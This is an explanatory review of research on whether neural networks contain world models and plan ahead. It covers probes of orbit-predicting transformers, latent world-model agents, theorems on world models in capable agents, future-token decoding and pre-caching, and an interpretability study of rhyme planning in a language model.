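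*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out which law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't even contain the distance. The same method found Newton's law every time for a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

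That comparison favours the simple predictor, which received quantities that the network had to infer. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, after which only the distance varied. The network should still have been able to do much better than it did.

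### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the planet network's data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. The network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's lists with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

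They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that small prediction errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. The best R² that a linear probe reached was approximately:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

With a long history, the network apparently does what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing along it. With two positions, it has to do something closer to Newton's method. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

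*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ≈ 2*r<sub>t</sub>* − *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (Δ*t*)² *a<sub>t</sub>*,

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the acceleration that gravity causes. Two positions give the first two terms, and the network has to supply the third.

The equation also makes the probe's success with two positions less surprising. It can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output, so an accurate network is already close to containing the force in linear form. The probes show only that the force can be decoded. Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive-bias probe on their networks, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would use force to learn a new task. They did show that Vafa and colleagues' negative result came from design choices rather than a general limit of transformers.

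The Keplerian network also predicted better over long periods, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Whether it has a world model in the dynamics sense depends on which changes the model has to cover. For undisturbed orbits, continuing the ellipse is enough. If a passing star pulled on the planet, the old ellipse would be wrong, and a network that could compute forces would have a better chance of predicting the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations for this reason. None of these networks takes an action as input, so they are closer to Andreas's orrery than to his simulator.

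### Systems with a built-in world model

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) applies the dynamics test to three systems that were designed with a world model. Each has an encoder, which turns observations into a list of numbers, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next list from the current one and an action.

Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that really follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *r*(*s*) be the system's encoding of state *s*, and let *f̂* be its learned dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

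- Equivariance: *f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) for every state and action. Encoding the state and then predicting must give the same result as letting the world move on and then encoding it.
- Injectivity: no two states have the same encoding. Without this condition, a system that encoded every state as zero and always predicted zero would pass.

*Latent rollout consistency* measures the first condition. The system encodes the start of an episode, then predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions and the recorded actions, without new observations. The score is the R² between its final prediction and its encoding of what really happened. A perfect prediction scores 100%, and one no better than always predicting the average scores 0%. Probes trained to decode the physical state test the second condition less directly.

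DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own encodings, and a separate planner then uses it to choose actions. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and touching a target with a two-jointed arm. These are some results for CartPole:

| System | Input | Consistency after 30 steps (%) | Reward |
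|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True physical state | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True physical state | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM | True physical state | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image plus true velocities | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM | One image plus true velocities | 94.4 | 195 |

TD-MPC2 balanced the pole almost equally well in both conditions, although with images its predictions were nearly worthless after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the networks that choose its actions may compensate for the poor dynamics model. An agent that gets a new image at every step also needs long predictions less. LeWM showed the reverse pattern. Its predictions from images were good over 30 steps, but the swing-up takes longer than that.

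Their summary slightly overstates their results. They say that no system solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This holds for systems given images, but LeWM came very close when it received the true state of the cart and pole. The evaluation also favoured LeWM, because it used episodes of random actions. Half of LeWM's training episodes were also random, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still fail the definition, which requires faithfulness for every state and action, but their predictions might be better in the situations they normally encounter.

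So a system can be designed as a world model and still not have one by this definition. High reward on one task doesn't show whether it has one, and it doesn't satisfy theorems about world models in capable agents, which assume success at a wide range of goals.

Another of their experiments shows why probes can't settle it either. They gave a CartPole planner the true simulator as its dynamics model and added random noise to each predicted step. The planner read the physical state directly, so the state remained perfectly decodable (R² = 1) however much noise they added, but rollout consistency and reward both fell. A probe on the current state measures what the system represents at that moment, so it can't detect errors in the system's predictions.

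Another test combined exact dynamics with a noisy encoder. Consistency collapsed, although decoding stayed accurate and reward could stay high. A low consistency score alone therefore doesn't show that the dynamics model is inaccurate, because a small error in the starting state can grow over a long prediction.

### Language models trained to write plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for similar gaps in a full-sized language model. They trained versions of Gemma-2-9B to write plans for two classic puzzles, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. Some versions learned from the shortest plans, some from random legal actions, and some from random actions that never returned to an earlier state. Nearly all of the models' plans for new puzzles of the same size were valid.

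Linear probes distinguished legal next actions from illegal ones almost perfectly in every version. Other parts of the state were harder to decode. A probe could detect whether the robot arm was empty but was poor at identifying which block was on top of which.

Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and ranked every possible next action by the probability that the model gave it. They counted how often all of the legal actions ranked above all of the illegal ones:

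| Training plans | Blocks (%) | Packages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80 | 82 |
| Random actions without repeated states | 36 | 33 |
| Shortest plans | 9 | 4 |

The models trained on the shortest plans contain information about which actions are legal, and they produce valid plans, but they give legal actions higher probability than illegal ones only when the legal actions belong to a good plan. Their training rewarded only good plans, so this isn't necessarily a defect, but it means that a test of output probabilities partly measures which actions training favored.

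The models trained on plain random actions did best on this ranking but worst on larger puzzles. With six blocks instead of the three to five used in training, they never reached the goal, while the other two versions reached it 53% and 59% of the time. Probes could still decode which actions were legal. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information, and they left the Myhill-Nerode metrics to later work. Their study is good evidence that the state is partly decodable, but it provides little evidence about whether the models can predict how moves change the puzzle.

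### How much can a world model leave out?

Full faithfulness is too strict as a general definition. A driver's map can omit the colour of the buildings, but injectivity would require different encodings for two streets that differ only in their paint. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that could serve any task, so they have a reason to keep every detail. They note that related definitions allow some loss of information.

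A weaker condition keeps the requirement to predict. Let φ(*s*) be a simplified description of the state. The description supports prediction if some function *F* satisfies

φ(*f*(*s*, *a*)) = *F*(φ(*s*), *a*)

for every state and action in the range that the claim covers. In other words, if two states have the same description now, they must still have the same description after any action. Paint passes this test because no turn depends on it.

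The grouping that Vafa and colleagues found in their networks, which is based on legal moves, is not enough to predict what happens next. On a line of five squares, squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, so a network could label all three "middle" and still identify every legal move. But a step to the right leads from square 2 to another middle square and from square 4 to the end of the line. A network with only the label "middle" could not predict which of these would happen, and it would start to make mistakes after one move.

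If φ gave every state the same description, it would satisfy the equation trivially, so φ must also determine something researchers choose in advance, such as the reward or the legal moves. If they choose the legal moves, the Myhill-Nerode states are the coarsest description that works.

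## If every capable agent provably contains a world model, what does the claim still say?

The claim means that an outsider could work out how the agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices, but it doesn't describe how the agent makes those choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) can prove this for agents of any design only because it uses "contain" in this sense.

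### The agents and their goals

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*), or *p* for short. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is any estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

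An agent is a rule that picks an action, without randomness, from the goal and the history so far. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every composite goal of depth up to *n*, it must satisfy

*P*(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible *P*(success)).

If the best agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

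### Asking the agent to bet

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push. An investigator who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two ways to succeed. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door then opens more than *k* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome.

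| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left arm |

The investigator raises *k* until the robot switches arms, which a perfect robot does at *k* = 3. The estimate is then 3/10, or 0.3. This is exactly right partly by luck, because a perfect robot would switch at the same point for any *p* between about 0.26 and 0.35. A robot with δ = 0.4 might already switch at *k* = 2, since 38.3% is more than 60% of 61.7%, giving an estimate of 0.2.

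Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each push takes two sub-goals (get to the door and push it, then get the required result) and the arm signal takes one. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the investigator recovers the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, this gives:

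| Maximum depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error falls faster, as the sum of two terms proportional to δ/√*n* and 1/*n*. Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 would be 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

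Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and considers only the current state and the goal, then for any limit δ below 1, some goal is deep enough to break it. The bound therefore holds only up to the depth at which the agent is still competent, so we can't use ever deeper goals to conclude that every imperfect agent has a nearly perfect model.

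At depth one, the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about the next state, nobody can narrow down any transition probability from its choices alone, even if it is optimal for every goal of this kind. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. Given two buttons, it would press the same one whether they worked 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

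### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would achieve at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For the sticky door with 100 pushes and δ = 0.4, it is about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

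He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten pushes, the original bet covers all 1,024 possible sequences of results, whereas each of his bets has only two options, such as "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut *m* times in a row". For *p* = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures (34.3%) to one success (30%), but one success to four failures (24.0%). These two choices show that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318.

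The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot with no sensors that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and since these goals have no deadline, wandering works as well as any other method. The robot only has to raise the correct arm at the start. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and points out that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without any information about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

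The sensorless robot has a world model in this sense but not in the decodable-state sense. An investigator can recover accurate transition probabilities from its choices, but nothing inside the robot can track where it is.

### What "contain" means

The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's internals, so it also covers a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An engineer could use a simulator to fill in the table and then delete the simulator. By the theorem's definition, the table would still contain a world model, because an investigator could recover the environment's transition probabilities from its entries. But the table never predicts a next state or simulates anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying they have shown that a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

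They also argue that a neural network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. This holds for the network's responses to many goals taken together. In any one run, the network only has to choose an arm, so its activations need not contain *p* in a form that a probe could read.

The experiment can't show whether agents without an explicit model develop one, because the agents tested had one by design. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities of a world with 20 states and 5 actions from random experience, and used these estimates to choose its actions. The recovery procedure used only those choices. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the procedure's average error was 0.066 at the shallowest setting and 0.031 at the deepest. It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing.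 This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model that exists.

A successful recovery doesn't help us decide whether an agent uses a simulator or a table, but there is a separate reason to doubt that a real network could be a table. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store an answer to each. A network that handled them all would need a more compact method, and an internal account of how actions change the world is a plausible one. But this argument depends on the network's limited size, which isn't an assumption of the theorem, and on success across a vast range of goals, whereas the recovery procedure needs only about *n* goals for each transition.

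### An older theorem with a bolder title

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gave cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, a similar slogan. In the paper, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means giving it the lowest possible entropy.

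If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes, it isn't among the best, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome. All the actions that a best regulator uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. The simplest of the best regulators thus always responds to the same event with the same action. Its actions are a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

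That is a very weak kind of model. Richens and colleagues object that the function could be constant, so a regulator that always did the same thing would qualify. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would also count as a good regulator. The word "every" in the title of the original paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is also too strong, because the proof allows equally successful regulators that are needlessly complicated and are not models.

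After listing many possible definitions of a model, Conant and Ashby remarked that one could seemingly make any assertion, including the title of their paper, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believed their own definition picked out a case worth stating. But they went on to conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Under their definition, this means that the brain's responses are a function of events in the environment, and few readers would take it that way.

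John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains that the theorem shows, at most, that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. A regulator can meet that condition without working out anything.

One of two ways to repair the claim is to keep the word "every" and weaken "has a model". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do this in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can always describe a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it acts and senses. Even a doorstop can be described this way, as having a single, unchanging belief that the environment is in one of the states where things go well. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial and that it comes partly from the observer.

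Wentworth keeps a strong meaning of "model" and adds conditions. The regulator receives information in two batches and must remember what matters from the first, using as little memory as possible. The second batch specifies which of many tasks to perform. If, for every pair of different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different actions, then an optimal regulator's memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first batch. This shows that the regulator stores information about the system's state, but not that it simulates what would happen next.

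The theorem of Richens and colleagues falls between these results. It is much more informative than the original good regulator theorem because it recovers specific numbers that a constant response could not supply. But it still shows only that the information is available from the agent's behaviour.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

Recovering a model from choices is a long-established method in decision theory. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility, and the preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities. Such results, known as representation theorems, don't require the person to calculate anything.

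Richens and colleagues point out that a representation theorem may assign beliefs to an agent that acts entirely at random, so those beliefs aren't evidence of what the agent has learned. They assume that the agent is competent in the real environment, rather than rational, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. If we assume instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it's wrong.

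The agent's competence has to be checked. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, a false model of the environment can be constructed in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell bad planning from wrong beliefs, so they certify transitions one at a time against the true probabilities. In a 625-state maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

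So "this agent has a world model" can be a testable claim about behaviour. It also has an advantage over claims based on probes, because the recovery procedure is the same for every agent and needs no training, so it can't learn the answer by itself. Richens and colleagues suggest that editing experiments like those on Othello-GPT risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly to an edited state must already have a causal world model. That objection would be fair if researchers had assumed that the network would respond correctly, but they measured its response, and the edits could have failed.

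The meaning of "world model" changes when someone uses the theorem to argue that a capable agent must simulate the future. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. "Model-free" usually describes an agent trained without a component that predicts the next state. The theorem does show that such an agent, if sufficiently general, must have learned how its environment behaves, which limits how capable it can become where the environment is hard to learn. It doesn't show that training has built such a predictor inside the agent. To show that, researchers would have to find predictions inside the agent and check that changing them changes its behavior.

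## Does carrying information about a later word count as planning?

Carrying information about a later word does not by itself count as planning. A network may carry it because the later word is predictable, or because information that helps predict the current word also bears on later ones. Even so, most of the early evidence for planning in language models showed only that they carried such information.

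### A network that counts in twos

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a network that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If its activations contain the current number *n*, which it needs to write *n* + 2, a linear probe can predict the hundredth number ahead with perfect accuracy, because the number *k* steps later is always *n* + 2*k*. The probe adds the 2*k*, while the network only adds two at each step and represents no later number or goal.

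Ordinary text is less regular, but much of it is predictable for similar reasons. A score for predicting later words therefore means little until we know how well a predictor could do without access to the network's internals.

### Later tokens in a single list of activations

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the activations at one position and one layer of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, reveal about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New", and the activations at "in" might also reveal "York".

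One method used linear maps. Another copied the activations into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would continue with "New York City". The most successful method replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial tokens trained to bring the information out.

The trained prompt did best at a middle layer, where it predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time. At the same layer, the linear maps were right about 25% of the time and the ordinary prompts about 20%. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens scored 20.1%.

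The activations seem to hold more information than a table of common word pairs, but the 48% is generous. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When they tested the token after next, they also added the correct next token to the trained prompt. GPT-J can often guess "York" from "New" alone, so a stricter baseline would keep the prompt and "New" but leave out the copied activations.

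Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Long names don't explain the result, since accuracy within names of several tokens was only 44%, but how predictable the text is in general might.

### Predicting the answer from the question

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made anticipation the definition of planning. If a probe on the prompt's activations predicts some attribute of the coming response better than a trivial guess, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning". They tested six attributes:

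- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
- which of four animals appears in a story
- which of five options the model chooses after explaining itself
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a statement matches the truth

The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the probes had one hidden layer. Random guessing would score 25% on the animals, 20% on the options and 50% on the last two attributes. The probes beat all these baselines, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well for length and number of steps.

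Random guessing is the wrong baseline, however. The models always wrote their most probable token, so the prompt fixed the entire response. Any activations that preserve the prompt therefore contain the response in principle, and the probe only tests how easily it can be extracted. A reader can tell from the prompt alone that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a capital city. A fairer baseline would predict the same attributes from the words of the prompt, or from the activations of a different model.

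The problem is clearest when a probe predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. The probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, so its success doesn't show that the model planned to answer wrongly.

Dong and colleagues also added examples from partway through responses, a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared. After "a chatty", for instance, "parrot" is much easier to guess than from the prompt alone. Both the training and test data included these examples, so the scores reflect activations from partway through the response as well as from the prompt.

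The added examples may explain another finding. When the researchers applied the probes throughout a response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They interpreted this as the model sketching a plan, writing word by word and then returning to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from the start of responses and from just before the crucial word, so one would expect the probes to do worst in between.

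When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and the chat models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than either. Dong and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models plan more than they can report, but it would also appear if length were easy to infer from the question. They leave open whether the decoded information influences the response, which is why later definitions of latent planning, including those of Hanna and Ameisen and of Nainani and colleagues, require interventions.

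### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving a trail

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for how a network's activations can help it with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something now only because it will be useful later. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the network computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

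Both are possible because of how transformers learn. Later positions can read the activations of earlier ones, so an error at a later position can change how the network computes at an earlier one. If ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> is the error in the prediction made at position *j*, and θ<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the network's weights as used at position *i*, the training signal is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>*j*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>.

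The terms with *j* greater than *i* train the network to prepare for later positions. *Myopic training* removes these terms, so the network can still read its earlier activations but isn't trained to make them useful later. The resulting increase in error, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number *x<sub>n</sub>* and a flag. If the flag is off, it has to output *x<sub>n</sub>*. If the flag is on, it has to output

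sin(10*x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>) + sin(10*x*<sub>*n*−2</sub>) + … + sin(10*x*<sub>*n*−10</sub>).

A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once. It does better to compute sin(10*x<sub>n</sub>*) at each position and store it, although that value is useless for the current output. Two-layer transformers had these errors, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero scores 1.26:

| How often the flag is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
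|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary networks learned to pre-cache even when the flag was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, a stored sine has a 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, chance of never being needed. Linear probes found the current sine in the first layer. The probes can't have computed it themselves, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship.

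This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but it isn't planning. The later inputs are random, so the network can't predict what it will have to output. It stores information for computing that output without representing a target outcome.

On real text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward.

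The gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which the researchers tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. They suggested that the larger models were "planning for the future" in a way that small ones could not. That wording is stronger than the result supports, since a myopia gap shows only that preparation helps, as it did with the sines. The Pythia models had also completed ordinary training before the researchers trained them further, so part of the gap may come from the switch in training method. And 2.8 billion parameters was small even in 2024, so the experiment shows a trend but doesn't provide an estimate of the gap in current models.

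### Which features predict the later tokens?

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, returned to the question by looking at individual features. They added another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions will also run at others where it isn't.

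Their results complicate the trend with size. They trained four-layer networks, far smaller than GPT-2, on simple children's stories. The error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 compared with GPT-2's 0.12. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable because the text and training differed, but small networks can clearly depend on pre-caching. Grammatical features such as parts of speech were about as easy to decode from the myopic networks as from the ordinary ones. In the ordinary networks, pre-caching helped produce a feature that tracked how far through the story a passage came.

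They then examined Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they could not afford to retrain. For each of 14,565 features, they removed the feature at one position *i* and measured the change *d<sub>j</sub>* in the model's prediction of each later token *j*. The ratio

*Q* = (*d*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + *d*<sub>*i*+3</sub> + …) / *d*<sub>*i*+1</sub>

is high for a feature that mostly affects later predictions, which suggests pre-caching, and low for one that mostly affects the next token. Many of the features with extreme values, high or low, had to do with code or the formal structure of text.

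Finally, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are decodable, the maps should have relied most on features with a high *Q*. At every distance, the maps relied less on these features than on others. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that the ability to predict later tokens arises "not from implicit planning".

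The experiment is good evidence about what Future Lens and similar methods detect. If a linear map can read later tokens mainly from features that serve the next token, its success gives little reason to think the network is preparing anything. But the result is a correlation across thousands of features in one layer of one model, so it could easily miss a few features that do represent a distant goal.

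Breadcrumbs and planning are compatible, so the conclusion about planning doesn't follow. Hanna and Ameisen's *accountant* feature helps with the next token, "an", so myopic training would reward it, and it could well have a low *Q* by Rofin and colleagues' measure. Yet it is the best example so far of a later word shaping the words before it. A stored sine is useful only later, but it represents no goal. Whether a feature helps now or later bears on why training produced it, but doesn't establish whether the network plans.

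### How far ahead, and how many routes?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid probes and measure how much information different parts of the computation share. They trained auxiliary networks to compress activations into a limited set of codes. One code summarised everything the model had computed about the prompt, apart from its last layer, and another summarised the last-layer activations that determine a given output token. They then counted how often the codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information

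*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other.

The models had the same design as the smallest GPT-3 and learned two artificial tasks. In the grammar task, they had to continue a sequence of symbols according to fixed rules. The information that the prompt's code shared with later outputs fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of nodes in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed high along the route. On routes with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

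Mutual information depends on how much later tokens vary between examples and how far the beginning determines them, which are properties of the text. Suppose the counting network starts from one of eight even numbers, chosen at random, and then counts in twos. The start determines every later number, so the start and any later number share log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of information at any distance, and the "horizon" is unlimited. If the network always starts from 0, each later number is certain in advance and the mutual information is zero, even though the network does the same thing in both cases.

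The rapid decline in the grammar task may therefore mean only that symbols in this grammar depend mostly on their neighbours. One could calculate how much information the prompt contains about each later token. That amount would be both a baseline and an upper limit, since the prompt's activations are a function of the prompt and can't contain more information about the output than the prompt does.

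Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They compare values only within one task, which avoids some problems, but some tokens in a task are still more predictable than others. For example, the last node before the goal appears next to the goal in the list of connections. A code that recorded the goal's neighbours would share information with that node even if the model hadn't yet worked out a route.

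Their other experiment has a better control. Each prompt contained two correct routes and an incorrect one, with no intermediate nodes in common. For prompts that the model solved, they compared how much information the prompt's code shared with the correct route that the model did *not* write and with the incorrect route:

| Routes | Training | Unused correct route ÷ incorrect route | Accuracy |
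|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens at once | 1.82 | 85% |

All three routes are in the prompt, so an encoding that copied all the connections equally should give a ratio near 1. The higher ratios suggest that the model had begun to separate correct routes from incorrect ones before it wrote anything. It might have used a shortcut, such as marking nodes close to the goal, and the effect is much weaker on the longer routes, where such a shortcut would help less.

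To show that the model also compares the two correct routes, researchers would have to change the information about one route in the model's activations, for example by making that route look blocked, and see whether the model switches to the other.

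## Why do studies of the same rhyming task disagree about planning?

The studies disagree partly because language models differ, but mostly because researchers use different criteria for planning. In each study, a model reads one or more lines of verse and has to write a line that rhymes. It could improvise, choosing the last word only when it gets there, or it could choose a word or sound beforehand and write a line that leads to it.

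### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

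When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" at one position at a time, which had an effect only at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the model would even write "green" in place of a correct rhyme.

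Changing a represented ending changed the words leading up to it, which is good evidence of goal-conditioned computation but not of search. Two candidates were active, but nothing shows that the model computed where each would lead and compared the results. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment.

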